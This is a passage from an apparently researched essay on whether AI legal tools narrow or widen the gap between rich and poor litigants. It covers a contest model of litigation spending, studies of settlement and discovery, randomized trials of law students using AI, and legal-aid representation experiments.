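The Engstroms consider several remedies and doubt most of them. Legislatures could change the law to favour plaintiffs, for instance by repealing caps on damages, but the Engstroms think this is unlikely while politics is so polarised and many voters think most lawsuits are frivolous. The legal scholar Stephen Yeazell has proposed a public database of settlements showing the damages claimed and the amount paid, but about half of the injury claims in which the claimant has a lawyer settle before anyone files a suit, so the courts have no record of them. The government could also build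 tools for everyone. That might work for sorting documents, but a public rival to Colossus would need the same missing settlement data.

They expect judges to regulate these tools under procedural rules written for paper documents. If a judge orders one side to share a program's output, the other side benefits, but companies have less reason to buy or develop such programs.

### Escalation

Equal access to AI might not help much either, because the value of one side's legal work in a lawsuit depends on what the other side produces. Curl and colleagues distinguish outputs, such as motions and briefs, from outcomes, such as a settled dispute. AI makes outputs cheaper, but if both sides respond by producing more of them, each may pay as much as before for the same outcome. Lawyers who bill by the hour have an extra reason to produce more.

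Curl and colleagues cite the move from paper to digital documents as a precedent. Searching became easier, but lawyers requested and sent more documents instead of finishing discovery faster. One association of defense lawyers estimated that the parties exchanged over 1,000 pages for every page shown at trial. Part of the purpose is to raise the other side's costs. In one case, a party printed its documents on dark red, foul-smelling paper so that the opposing lawyers would feel ill reading them. Curl and colleagues admit that the evidence on how digitisation affected costs is limited, so the precedent shows that escalation can happen but not how much of the saving it used up.

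### A contest model

A simple contest model makes the argument precise. The poorer side puts in effort x and the richer side puts in effort y, where a unit of effort is a fixed amount of useful legal work. The plaintiff, here the poorer side, wins with probability x/(x+y). Let S1 be what the case is worth to the poorer side and c1 what a unit of effort costs it, and let S2 and c2 be the same for the richer side. The poorer side expects to gain

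S1 × x/(x+y) − c1 × x.

It keeps adding effort until one more unit brings in only as much as it costs, which happens when S1 × y/(x+y)² = c1. The same reasoning for the richer side gives S2 × x/(x+y)² = c2. Dividing one equation by the other gives

x/y = (S1/c1) / (S2/c2).

Each side's effort is therefore proportional to its stake divided by its cost per unit of effort. Suppose the case is worth 100 to both sides, and a unit of effort costs the poorer side 3 and the richer side 1, perhaps because the poorer side has to learn the law first. The poorer side then puts in a third as much effort and wins 25 percent of the time.

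| | Cost per unit (poorer, richer) | Effort (poorer, richer) | Money each side spends | Poorer side wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 3, 1 | 6.25, 18.75 | 18.75 | 25% |
| Both costs halve | 1.5, 0.5 | 12.5, 37.5 | 18.75 | 25% |
| Only the poorer side's cost halves | 1.5, 1 | 16, 24 | 24 | 40% |
| Only the richer side's cost halves | 3, 0.5 | 4.1, 24.5 | 12.2 | 14% |

When the cost of legal work halves for both sides, each side does twice as much of it, spends the same amount as before and gets the same result. This is the escalation argument in its purest form. The bottom row shows the outcome the Engstroms fear, in which both sides spend less, but the poorer side does so because fighting has become less worthwhile.

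Unequal stakes can keep the poorer side at a disadvantage even when both sides have the same costs. A company that expects to face the same claim again may value a win at 300 because it also wants the precedent. At the original costs, the poorer side then wins 10 percent of the time. If AI gave both sides the same cost of 1, the poorer side would win 25 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the stakes were equal.

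The poorer side can also have more at stake. If an eviction would cost a tenant 300 and losing would cost the landlord 100, the model predicts that she has an even chance of winning despite her higher legal costs. But that prediction assumes she spends 75 on the case, which a tenant who is behind on the rent probably doesn't have.

### The cost of getting into court

The analysis so far covers only cases where both sides have already decided to fight. To get that far, a person has to learn that she can sue or respond, find the right form, pay the fee and perhaps miss a day's work. In the first row of the table, the poorer side wins 25 on average and spends 18.75 to do it, which leaves her 6.25 (100 × 0.25²). If getting into court costs 10, she stays out and the other side keeps everything. If AI cuts that cost to 1, she files and comes out 5.25 ahead on average. She now wins a quarter of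 the time instead of never, even though AI hasn't improved her chances in a contested case.

Better tools for the richer side can undo this. When only the richer side's cost of effort halves, the case is worth about 2 to the poorer litigant. She would still file if filing cost 1, but not if it cost 3. Repeat players also have entry costs. A debt buyer that spends $200 on each suit will ignore a $150 debt, but it may sue if software cuts the cost to $50.

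In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) study the decision to file in more detail, using a model adapted from Gary Becker's 1965 work on home production. In Becker's model, a household chooses between buying something and making it at home. In Shah and Levy's version, a person with a legal claim can hire a lawyer, do the legal work herself or drop the claim, and she picks whichever leaves her best off. A lawyer usually wins her more money but charges a fee. Doing the work herself takes time and effort, and each additional hour is harder and adds less to the likely award.

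She hires the lawyer if the fee is lower than the extra award a lawyer would win plus the value of the effort she would save. AI makes her own work easier and better, so a lawyer is worth less to her. The table shows how this could affect two people, using invented dollar amounts and a lawyer's fee of $6,000 in both cases.

| | With a lawyer | Alone, before AI | Alone, with AI | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
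| Worker with a small claim | $5,000 − $6,000 = −$1,000 | $2,000 − $2,500 = −$500 | $2,500 − $1,000 = $1,500 | Used to drop the claim, now files alone |
| Worker with a larger claim | $9,000 − $6,000 = $3,000 | $4,000 − $2,500 = $1,500 | $5,500 − $1,000 = $4,500 | Used to hire a lawyer, now files alone |

The worker with the larger claim ends up $1,500 better off, even though her expected award falls from $9,000 to $5,500. In court records, that drop would look like a worse outcome for workers.

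Shah and Levy also explain that lawyers should gain less from the same tool because they already produce adequate documents, so extra productivity improves their clients' net results less than it does for people without a lawyer. They expect self-representation to grow most in the kinds of cases where it was already common, because many people in those cases were close to going without a lawyer. Before AI, people represented themselves in 31 percent of federal foreclosure cases and 3 percent of patent cases. People may also learn from a chatbot about claims they did not know they had, an effect Shah and Levy leave for later research to separate out.

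Their model has no opponent, so the $2,500 that the first worker expects to win stays the same even if her employer's lawyers start using AI too. The contest model includes an opponent, but it assumes that more effort by one side can always offset more effort by the other.

### A ceiling on quality

That assumption cannot hold in every case. Curl and colleagues note that there is a limit to how complicated some legal doctrines are, and that courts cap the length of briefs. Once a tenant has shown with photographs and dated letters that the landlord ignored a broken boiler, another thirty pages from either side may not change much.

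Suppose that effort beyond 20 units adds nothing. Before AI, neither side in the example reaches that limit, so the poorer side still wins 25 percent of the time. When both sides' costs halve, the richer side would put in 37.5 units without the limit but stops at 20, while the poorer side goes up to about 16.5. The poorer side's chance of winning rises to about 45 percent. If its cost per unit fell further, from 1.5 to 1.25, both sides would reach the limit and the odds would be even.

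With a ceiling on useful legal work, the same price cut that changed nothing before removes most of the advantage. Which result is closer to the truth depends on the case. Debt and eviction suits with a few standard defenses probably have a low ceiling, while a large employment suit with a million emails may have one too high for either side to reach. Some reforms that Curl and colleagues discuss would deliberately lower the ceiling, such as having a judge appoint one neutral expert instead of letting each side hire its own.

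### Judges' limited time

Both models also assume that courts give every case the attention it needs. The legal scholar Yonathan Arbel predicts that AI will increase the volume of litigation two- to fivefold, an estimate that Curl and colleagues call very rough but conservative. Judges could respond by making it harder to file or restricting litigants' use of AI, either of which would hurt poor litigants most. They could also hand cases to assistants, as some courts have done with debt suits, or take longer to decide them, and delay already favours repeat players.

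Hiring more judges would be the most direct answer, but Arbel doubts this is politically realistic. He calculates that giving the federal courts all the money now spent on civil legal aid, about $2.7 billion, would raise their capacity by at most 30 percent. Courts could also use AI themselves, and one early report suggests that it is helping Brazilian courts decide cases faster. Curl and colleagues think people will still want a human judge to decide, which limits how much courts can rely on AI.

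### Settlement and who knows what

Most disputes settle, and the contest model can show what they might settle for. At the original costs, the poorer side expects to net 6.25 from a trial and will accept anything above that. The richer side expects to keep 56.25 of its 100, so it will pay up to 43.75 to avoid the trial. If they split the difference, the poorer side gets 25. When only the richer side's costs halve, the settlement range falls to about 2 to 27, and the midpoint to about 14. Software that cuts only the richer side's costs can therefore shift money to that side even when cases settle.

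Cheaper litigation may also make settlement rarer. Thompson (2024), in *AI and the law*, argues that it weakens the incentive to settle, since parties settle partly to save on lawyers. Suppose a claim for $100,000 has an even chance of success and a trial would cost each side $20,000. Any settlement between $30,000 and $70,000 leaves both better off. If the trial costs each side only $10,000, the range shrinks to between $40,000 and $60,000, and two parties who disagree about their chances are less likely to agree on a figure. In the contest model, the range stays the same when legal work becomes half as expensive for both sides, because they spend the savings on extra work. So if escalation is strong, AI may not lead to many more trials.

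Engstrom and Gelbach look at what happens when only defendants can predict how a case will end. They start from a standard model in which the plaintiff names a price and the defendant accepts it or goes to trial. Suppose an insurer faces 100 injury claims for $100,000 each. Half have a 70 percent chance of success and half have a 30 percent chance, but nobody can tell which are which. Every claimant asks for $50,000, and a trial would cost each side $10,000. The insurer expects a trial to cost it $60,000 on average, $50,000 in damages plus its own $10,000 in costs, so it settles every claim.

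Then the insurer buys software that can tell strong claims from weak ones. It still settles the strong claims, which would cost it $80,000 each at trial, but it refuses to pay $50,000 to settle a weak claim that would cost it $40,000 at trial.

| | Before the software | After the software |
|---|---|---|
| Strong claimants receive | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Weak claimants receive, after trial costs | $50,000 | $20,000 |
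| Insurer pays per claim, on average | $50,000 | $45,000 |
| Claimants who win at trial | No trials | 30% |

Claimants as a group lose three times as much as the insurer saves, and the difference is spent on trials. Even if the weak claimants were overpaid before, all the court rulings now come from weak claims, which is the "litigation of losers" again. The result depends on claimants still asking for $50,000 and the insurer not sharing its predictions. Engstrom and Gelbach conclude that one-sided use helps the user and harms the opponent, but they call this a contestable intuition that nobody has rigorously tested.

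### Discovery

Engstrom and Gelbach are more hopeful about discovery costs. With predictive coding, lawyers label a sample of documents as relevant or privileged (protected from disclosure to the other side), and a program learns from the labels to sort the rest. Studies they review found it at least as good as human reviewers at finding relevant documents, and much cheaper. An expert witness in one tax case estimated that it would cut the bill from $500,000 to $80,000.

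Engstrom and Gelbach predict that discovery will get cheaper overall and that the gap between the two sides' costs will shrink, because whoever holds the documents has to review all of them before handing any over. In a study of federal cases from 2008, the typical defendant spent $5,400 on discovery and the typical plaintiff $3,000. Engstrom and Gelbach acknowledge that total costs may not fall if judges respond by approving broader requests, the outcome Curl and colleagues warn about.

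A smaller difference in costs does not necessarily help the poorer side. An employee suing a large company gains some bargaining power because the company would have to spend a lot to search its files. Engstrom and Engstrom point out that if searching gets cheaper and judges allow the same amount of discovery as before, the company keeps the savings and the employee loses some of that power. If judges let her ask for more documents, she gets better evidence. Search software also makes it easier for the company's lawyers to cheat. One wrong label in the sample used to train it can hide a whole category of documents, and a small team can keep that secret more easily than a large one.

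Cheaper discovery could help plaintiffs even before discovery begins. In decisions from 2007 and 2009, the Supreme Court began requiring complaints to show that a claim is plausible, partly to spare defendants the expense of discovery on weak claims. Engstrom and Gelbach think cheap document review weakens that justification. A looser standard would help plaintiffs whose evidence is in the defendant's files, but courts would have to relax it. The change would matter little to most tenants and debtors, whose cases usually involve few documents.

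### Changes to the law itself

Thompson's main subject is how cheaper legal work will change legal rules over time. He expects AI to have two opposite effects on contracts. Lawyers will be able to write more thorough ones, which leaves less to argue about later. But suing over a gap will also be cheaper, so people will have less reason to fill gaps in advance. Thompson can't say in general which effect is stronger. He expects fewer lawsuits in areas such as commercial real estate, where any mistake is expensive, and more over mass-produced consumer goods.

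Tort law, which covers accidents and injuries, is simpler because strangers who collide on the road have no contract. The only change that matters there is that lawsuits get cheaper, so Thompson expects more of them. He relies on 1977 articles by George Priest and Paul Rubin, who argued that people challenge inefficient rules more often than efficient ones because inefficient rules cost them more. With more lawsuits, courts would replace inefficient tort rules sooner.

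This doesn't fit well with the Engstroms' prediction that the same lawsuits will tilt the law towards insurers. A qualification in Rubin's article may explain the difference. He expected the law to become efficient where both sides care about future cases, but where only one does, he expected precedents to move in that side's favour whether or not the result is efficient. Insurers care about future cases and injured drivers rarely do, though a law firm that handles hundreds of similar injury claims has some interest in the rules. If AI leads injured people to file alone instead of hiring such a firm, insurers will face fewer opponents who care about precedent.

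## Experiments with lawyers and law students

The contest model shows what follows if AI makes legal work cheaper, but not how much cheaper it becomes or who gains most. Randomized trials, which assign access to AI tools by lot, can measure both. Most participants so far have been law students. If AI helps weak workers more than strong ones, an inexperienced lawyer can catch up with a specialist. If a general chatbot does as well as a paid legal product, paying for software gives a rich party little advantage.

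### GPT-4 in 2023

The idea that AI evens out legal ability came from studies of exams. *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2023) compared law students' exam scores with and without GPT-4, then the best model available. Access raised scores on simple multiple-choice questions but not on complex essays. The weakest students gained about 45 percentile points and the strongest lost about 20. With careful prompting, GPT-4 alone beat both the average student without AI and the average student using GPT-4. But the groups with and without AI were not perfectly matched, and exams are a poor guide to legal practice.

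Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, tested how GPT-4 affected law students' performance on realistic legal tasks. They enrolled 60 students at the University of Minnesota in the summer of 2023, and 59 finished. After about two hours of video lessons on GPT-4, the students drafted a complaint in a federal civil rights suit, a house-painting contract, a page of an employee handbook and a memo advising a client whether to put an allergen warning on a product. Each student did two tasks with GPT-4 and two without. The researchers graded the work on a four-point scale without knowing who had used AI.

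| Task | Grade without GPT-4 | Grade with GPT-4 | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 3.14 | 3.31 | −24% |
| Contract | 3.00 | 3.24 | −32% |
| Handbook page | 3.20 | 3.26 | −21% |
| Client memo | 2.92 | 2.85 | −12% |

All four time savings were statistically significant, but among the grades only the contract's improvement was.

To see whether GPT-4 narrowed the gap between students, Choi and colleagues checked how well a student's grade on one task predicted the grade on another. Without AI, a student who scored one point higher on the other tasks scored 0.66 points higher on the complaint. With GPT-4, the difference was only 0.16 points. On the contract, it fell from 0.56 to 0.19. The gap did not narrow on the remaining two tasks, where GPT-4 also barely changed the average grade. On one of these, the handbook page, there was almost no gap to narrow, because students' other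 grades barely predicted their grade on it even without AI.

Fast and slow workers saved about the same amount of time. Under the contest model, equal savings would not help the weaker side. Any help would have to come from better quality, and the average quality gains were small.

### A paid legal tool against a general model

The next trial, reported in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026), compared two kinds of software. In October 2024, 127 students from Minnesota and Michigan each did six assignments: two with OpenAI's o1-preview, two with Vincent AI and two with neither. o1-preview is a general "reasoning" model, which works through a problem before it answers. Vincent AI is a paid legal product from vLex that uses retrieval-augmented generation.

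Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* lists the six assignments: a client email, a legal memo, a nondisclosure agreement, a motion to combine cases, a persuasive letter and an analysis of a complaint. Graders who did not know which tool a student had used scored each piece for accuracy, analysis, organization, clarity and professionalism.

Vincent AI and o1-preview both raised quality on four of the six assignments. The gains were 10 to 28 percent with o1-preview and 8 to 15 percent with Vincent AI, according to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025). Only o1-preview deepened the legal analysis, on three assignments. Neither tool improved the nondisclosure agreement, and neither consistently improved accuracy. Vincent AI saved somewhat more time (14 to 37 percent) than o1-preview (12 to 28 percent).

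Graders found 3 hallucinations in work done with the paid tool, Vincent AI, compared with 11 in work done with o1-preview, a general model, and 4 in work done without AI. Each condition covered about 250 assignments, so o1-preview's rate was only about one per 23. A lawyer who checks each citation would lose little by using the general model, but someone who cannot check may lose a lot.

The two products ran on different models, so the result doesn't show that legal features are worthless. The trial's registration, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (2024), describes Vincent AI as built on GPT-4o, which lacks o1-preview's step-by-step reasoning. The trial therefore showed a better general model outperforming a weaker one with legal features added. Schwarcz and colleagues expect a product that combines legal features with the better model to outperform either alone, and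 vendors have begun to build such products.

The students rated Vincent AI as more helpful for quality and o1-preview as more helpful for speed, although o1-preview had produced the larger quality gains. A law firm that chose software based on its lawyers' impressions might therefore pay more for a tool that improves their work less.

Schwarcz said in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that these two tools, unlike GPT-4, helped everyone, including the high performers. He did not say whether the weaker students gained more than the stronger ones. If both groups gained equally, the gap between them did not change.

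Two law firms and the two law schools paid for the trial, and OpenAI and vLex gave the students free access. One author works for Ogletree Deakins, the law firm that helped build Walmart's litigation software.

### AI at the start and AI at the end

Lawyers also worry that people who lean on AI will not understand their own cases. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* (Bednar, Cleveland and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the fall of 2025 with about 100 second- and third-year law students at Minnesota, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Students had 75 minutes to read five sources on an obscure point of property law and summarise the rule, then 10 minutes for a closed-book test. They had an hour to write a memo applying the rule to a client's problem and 20 minutes to revise it. One group used Gemini for the reading and summary and again for the revision, and the other used it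 only for the revision. The time limits come from Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*

Students who used Gemini wrote first memos that were 50 to 70 percent better and finished them faster, according to the University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights*. The researchers had predicted that these students would do worse once they lost the tool. Instead, they understood the law as well as the other students, and they wrote better memos on the client's problem when nobody had AI.

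The advantage disappeared when the researchers controlled for the quality of each student's first memo. Schwarcz concludes that Gemini had helped students grasp the rule. But the students could look at their first memo while writing the second, so the AI group may also have benefited from having better notes. A tenant's lawyer in a hallway negotiation would gain either way, as long as she could bring the notes.

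When everyone revised with Gemini, weak memos improved and strong ones got worse. Schwarcz suspects that tired students with 20 minutes left accepted changes that blurred precise arguments. The gap narrowed partly because the best work declined. Poorer litigants can't count on that decline, because a specialist who notices the problem can skip the last edit or allow more time for it.

### Training and the design of the tool

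Access to AI alone may not help. Chen and Bao (2026), in *Training for Technology*, randomly divided 164 law students taking an exam into three groups: no AI, optional AI, and optional AI with about ten minutes of training. Only 26 percent of the untrained group used the AI, and access did not improve their grades. Compared with untrained access, training raised use to 41 percent and grades by 0.27 points, about a third of a letter grade. It seems to have worked mostly by getting more students to use the AI, though the estimates are too imprecise to be sure. Almost any legal aid office could afford ten minutes of training, but a person without a lawyer may have nobody to provide it.

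The design of legal software can matter as much as training. For *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) asked 206 law students to review legal complaints. Software that highlighted important passages cut review time by 30 percent with no measured loss of quality, while one-sentence AI summaries made no difference. Consumer chatbots did not readily offer such highlighting then, so people who could pay for specialised software had an advantage. Two of the four authors work for Thomson Reuters, which sells legal software.

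One trial tested a tool for the court instead of a party. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment that grew out of the Los Angeles court's project on default judgments, described earlier. The researchers first audited 188 debt cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. They found that it should have refused 4 percent outright and reduced the amount in another 10 percent.

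Sixty-six law students reviewed debt cases, half of them with an assistant built on GPT-4.1 that linked each recommendation to a passage in the file. The students with the assistant were correct roughly 5 percentage points more often and took 26 percent less time. They caught 94 percent of the cases in which the plaintiff had asked for too much, compared with 61 percent for the other students, though each group had only 18 such reviews. They sometimes accepted bad advice on points that unaided students got right, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes.

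Even the students without AI were far stricter than the court, which had rejected none of the requests in one sample although six had defects that should have ended the case. The students had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case, while the court's attorneys have about four minutes. A checklist and more staff time might therefore provide some of the benefit for absent defendants without any AI.

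### Errors in legal research tools

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) suggests that legal research products have only a small advantage over general chatbots, mainly in their sources. Vendors have marketed these products as avoiding many of the chatbots' risks, as *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) notes. Large law firms helped write *VLAIR*'s 200 research questions, which Vals AI put to three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), to ChatGPT and to lawyers who could not use generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians scored the answers without knowing where they came from.

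The legal products and ChatGPT were equally accurate, at 80 percent. The legal products scored 6 points higher for citing relevant and valid sources, which matters because judges have fined lawyers for citing cases that do not exist. ChatGPT was more accurate on five of the ten question types. It was also the only participant whose scores did not drop when a question involved the laws of more than one state or court system.

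The unaided lawyers scored lowest overall, at 69 percent compared with 74 to 78 percent for the AI products, but they beat the products on four types of question. Vals AI thinks the lawyers lost points because their answers were shorter. The lawyers had two weeks to answer, while the AI products had one prompt each with no follow-up.

Neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters took part, so the test cannot show whether the best-known products do better. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and those that had signed up for research in an earlier round opted out of this one. At least one participant is also a Vals AI customer. For a small firm deciding whether to pay for a research subscription, the results still suggest that ChatGPT gets the law right about as often as the subscription products, whose main advantage is better citations.

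### What changed between model generations

The gains in quality grew from one trial to the next, while the time savings changed less.

| Trial | Model and date | Change in quality | Change in time | Strong and weak students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | GPT-4, 2023 | −2% to +8% | 12–32% less | Gap narrowed on two of four tasks |
| Schwarcz and colleagues | o1-preview, 2024 | +10–28% on four of six tasks | 12–28% less on five tasks | Both gained |
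| Schwarcz and colleagues | Vincent AI, 2024 | +8–15% on four of six tasks | 14–37% less on five tasks | Both gained |
| Bednar and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | +50–70% on the first memo | Less | Weak gained and strong lost in the final edit |

The tasks and grading scales differ, so the percentages show only the direction of change. Contracts were GPT-4's best task in 2023, yet neither of the 2024 tools improved the nondisclosure agreement. Some of the progress came from students being able to upload the whole packet by 2025, when in 2023 they had to paste in cases and statutes two or three pages at a time.

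The early hope that AI would reduce differences in ability may have depended on GPT-4's limits. A strong writer gains little from a mediocre assistant but can gain from a good one. Schwarcz predicts, though he has no data yet, that senior lawyers will get more out of AI than junior ones because they know what to ask and can tell when an answer is wrong. If he is right, better models could widen the gap between an experienced defense lawyer and a newly qualified tenant lawyer.

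Gemini 2.5 Pro was the newest model in these trials, but Google had released two newer versions by the time the study appeared in April 2026. Evidence on more recent systems comes from tests of the models themselves. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026), published in November, reports that models that do well on single legal tasks cannot yet reliably complete demanding work with many steps. As long as that holds, litigants need someone to supervise the software, and repeat players already employ such people.

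### What a trial leaves out

Schwarcz thinks his students are good stand-ins for first- and second-year associates at a law firm. He would like to test experienced lawyers, but a trial needs about 100 participants, and paying that many lawyers for three hours is expensive. Minnesota's law school ranked sixteenth in the country when Choi and colleagues ran their trial, and their participants had volunteered for a study of AI. Even a weak student there may be stronger than many practising lawyers, so the trials are weak evidence about the much larger differences between lawyers in real cases.

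The students also had the opposite incentive to lawyers who bill by the hour. Choi and colleagues paid each student $300 however long the work took, which rewarded finishing early.

None of the tasks took more than five hours, and researchers supplied the legal sources for most of them. No task involved finding a missing witness, calming a frightened client or deciding whether to settle. A separate field trial followed legal aid lawyers in their ordinary work, and other experiments tested people with no legal training.

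Graders in these trials scored the students' work against a rubric, with no reply from an opposing lawyer, but a judge also reads the other side's answer. The levelling that Choi and colleagues found on the complaint depends on both lawyers using the same model with the same training. If the stronger lawyer also has her firm's past briefs and a colleague to check the draft, the gap might not narrow at all. No trial recorded a ruling or a settlement, so nobody knows whether a complaint that scored 3.31 instead of 3.14 would have won the client any more money.

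## Experiments with people who have no lawyer

The law students in the trials above received a packet containing their legal sources and their client's facts. A tenant who asks a chatbot about her eviction has to supply the facts herself and then go to court alone. Her position is closest to that of someone who gets limited legal help, where a lawyer does part of the work, such as filling in a form, and the client does the rest. Researchers ran randomized trials of such help more than a decade before chatbots could offer it. Unlike the student trials, these recorded how the cases ended.

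### Full and limited help in eviction cases

Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy (2013), in *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance*, describe a randomised trial in a Massachusetts District Court, where a legal aid organisation had more eviction clients than it could represent. The organisation used a lottery to choose which tenants to offer a lawyer for the whole case. Almost all the tenants in both groups had help from a staff lawyer with their answer and their discovery requests. About two-thirds of the tenants with the offer still had their homes when the case ended, compared with about one-third of the others. In cases that were mainly about money, tenants with the offer came out ahead by an average of 9.4 months' rent, in payments or waived debt, compared with 1.9 months for the others.

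The same researchers ran a companion trial in a Massachusetts Housing Court, with 184 cases according to J-PAL's *Legal Representation and Housing Court Cases in the United States*. In *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?*, Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy (2012) reported no statistically significant evidence from this trial that offering full representation by a lawyer changed who kept the home, how much money changed hands or the court's workload.

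In slides that set the two trials side by side, Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy list several differences between them.

| | District Court | Housing Court |
|---|---|---|
| How tenants reached the program | Lawyers sought them out and screened them | Tenants came on their own, with no screening |
| Help for tenants without the offer | Staff lawyer's help with answer and discovery | The same help available, plus referral to a "lawyer for the day" |
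| Style of the full lawyers | "Aggressive, confrontational, scary" | Deal-brokering |
| Effect of the full offer | Large | None detected |

Any of three things could explain the results. A program that picks its own clients can choose people for whom a lawyer will make a difference. A confrontational lawyer may win terms that a lawyer seeking a deal would not ask for. The Housing Court tenants who lost the lottery could still get a lawyer for the day, who helps people at the courthouse when their case comes up. If that lawyer did most of what a lawyer handling the whole case would have done, the comparison would show little difference. Two small trials cannot separate these explanations.

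A chatbot that drafts an answer and a list of discovery requests offers roughly the help already given to the tenants who fared worse in the District Court, two-thirds of whom lost their homes. It may offer less, since a staff lawyer had worked on those tenants' forms. The chatbot also can't stand beside the tenant in the hallway when the landlord's lawyer proposes a deal. Similarly, a non-randomized study of tenants in one California court, summarised by the research database Legal Aid Research, found that help with drafting a response had no measurable effect on the final outcomes of their cases.

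But every tenant in the Massachusetts trials could get some help, so the trials compared full representation with limited help, not limited help with none. A tenant who would otherwise default may gain a good deal just from filing an answer, even if a lawyer would help her more.

### Unemployment appeals

In another trial, full representation made no detectable difference to who won. Greiner and Pattanayak's *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance* (2012) studied people in the Boston area who had claimed unemployment benefits. Either the claimant or the employer had appealed the state's first decision, and an administrative law judge would hear the case afresh. The Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, a student-run office with faculty supervision, could not take every caller, so it let the researchers decide by lottery who was offered representation. The students prepared clients to testify, looked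 for witnesses, questioned them at the hearing and often wrote a legal memo.

Among 207 claimants, 76 percent of those with an offer won, compared with 72 percent of those without one. A gap that size could easily arise by chance. The researchers' preferred estimate of the effect ranges from a loss of 6 percentage points to a gain of 9, so a modest benefit is still possible.

The offer did slow cases down. Cases with an offer took about 53 days from first interview to decision, compared with 37 for the rest. After statistical adjustment, the median delay was about 12 days. Roughly a third of the bureau's clients had been wrongly refused by the state and would eventually win, so many of them probably waited longer for money they were owed. A tenant, by contrast, usually benefits from delay because she stays housed in the meantime.

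Greiner and Pattanayak suggest several reasons why good lawyering might not have raised the win rate. People who found and called the bureau's number may have been unusually capable. The questions in these cases may be fairly simple. The hearing may also suit people without lawyers, since the judge asks many of the questions, much as in the investigating courts that Galanter favoured. If this last explanation is right, a chatbot would help claimants little in such hearings because they need less help.

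Around 39 percent of the claimants without an offer probably found a representative elsewhere, which would shrink any difference between the groups. The researchers' estimate of the effect of actually having a representative ranged from a 14-point loss to a 23-point gain, which they called "so wide as to be useless".

People who find a lawyer after one office turns them down are not typical. Greiner and Pattanayak call them "Go-Getters" and suspect that their energy and persistence would help them win without a lawyer. They could not identify such people in their data, and education, the variable they had most hoped would help predict who could manage alone, was of little use. They dismiss dozens of earlier studies that simply compared represented and unrepresented people, and trust only two, both randomized. Comparing litigants who used a chatbot with litigants who did not would run into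 the same problem.

The students sometimes had the claimant herself request the case file from the employer, because a letter from the bureau might remind the employer of the hearing and lead it to send a lawyer. Helping one side can prompt the other to put in more effort. Whether papers that a claimant drafts with a chatbot have this effect may depend on whether the employer can tell that she used one.

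### What people leave out

The quality of help with legal documents depends on the facts that go into them. In *LexPilot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well people without legal training select those facts. They recruited 16 undergraduates in China, eight of them studying law, and gave each student 50 real civil cases. For each case, the student had two minutes to read the facts and the plaintiff's claims. The researchers then took the text away, and the student wrote to an imaginary legal assistant as the plaintiff, describing the case and asking whether the court would support the claims.

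Each case depended on two disputed points, and two legal experts had marked the details that decided them. The law students included 86.6 percent of those details and the others 68.1 percent, although the others' messages were almost as long. The law students mentioned both details in 79 percent of their messages, and the others did so in 56 percent. Law students still missed about one detail in seven, so some of the loss comes from forgetting. The test used strangers' cases. People know their own disputes far better, but they may be angry about parts that do not matter in law.

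*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) describes an older experiment with a mock online court that found much the same thing. Laypeople and lawyers drafted claims from identical facts, and the laypeople were less effective at reporting the relevant facts. Retired judges who did not know who had written each claim rated the lay versions lower overall, with outliers in both directions.

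Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot, "I'm two months behind on rent and got court papers, what do I do?" Her heating has been broken since November and she told the landlord in writing, which in many places would be her best defense. She doesn't mention this because she thinks the case is about the rent. The model accurately explains how to ask for a payment plan, but she misses her defense. A tenant lawyer using the same model would have mentioned the heating at the start.

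In 2023 Frank Bold, a Czech organisation that combines a law firm with a nonprofit advice centre, let the public put legal questions to GPT-4 through its website. *LLMs & Legal Aid* (Kuk and Harasta, 2025) analysed 3,847 questions from 1,252 users over about 12 weeks. Half were 117 characters or shorter, and a few were single words such as "rent" or "divorce". Only 30 percent contained any facts about the user's situation. About 65 percent were requests for information about the law, and the other 35 percent were requests for advice on what to do, including estimates of cost and the chances of winning.

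Some users instead gave too much information, pasting in whole documents and email histories. Kuk, who ran the experiment, found the amount of personal detail "staggering" when he removed it from the data. He and Harasta suspect that people included everything because they were afraid of leaving out something essential.

The Czech figures come from an early, limited tool that gave one answer to each question and could not ask for more facts. Most users (55 percent) asked only once. People who now hold long conversations with chatbots may well give more facts. GPT-4o sorted the questions into categories, and nobody checked the sorting. The study did not examine whether the answers were right or what users did with them.

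### Do legal benchmarks overstate the help?

Developers usually measure a model's legal ability with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. Lou and Shin argue that benchmarks measure the wrong thing for a person without a lawyer, because someone with legal training has already put the facts in order, removed the irrelevant ones and explained what stage the case has reached. They call this preparation "lawyering" and applying the law to the prepared question "legal reasoning". On this view, a benchmark score is the best result a model can give, and a self-represented person will get a worse one.

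They also predict that better models could increase inequality, because models improve on well-formed questions, which lawyers can supply and self-represented people can't. They cite a 2025 study by Kirichenko and colleagues, which found that training models to reason made them 24 percent worse on average at declining to answer questions that lacked necessary information.

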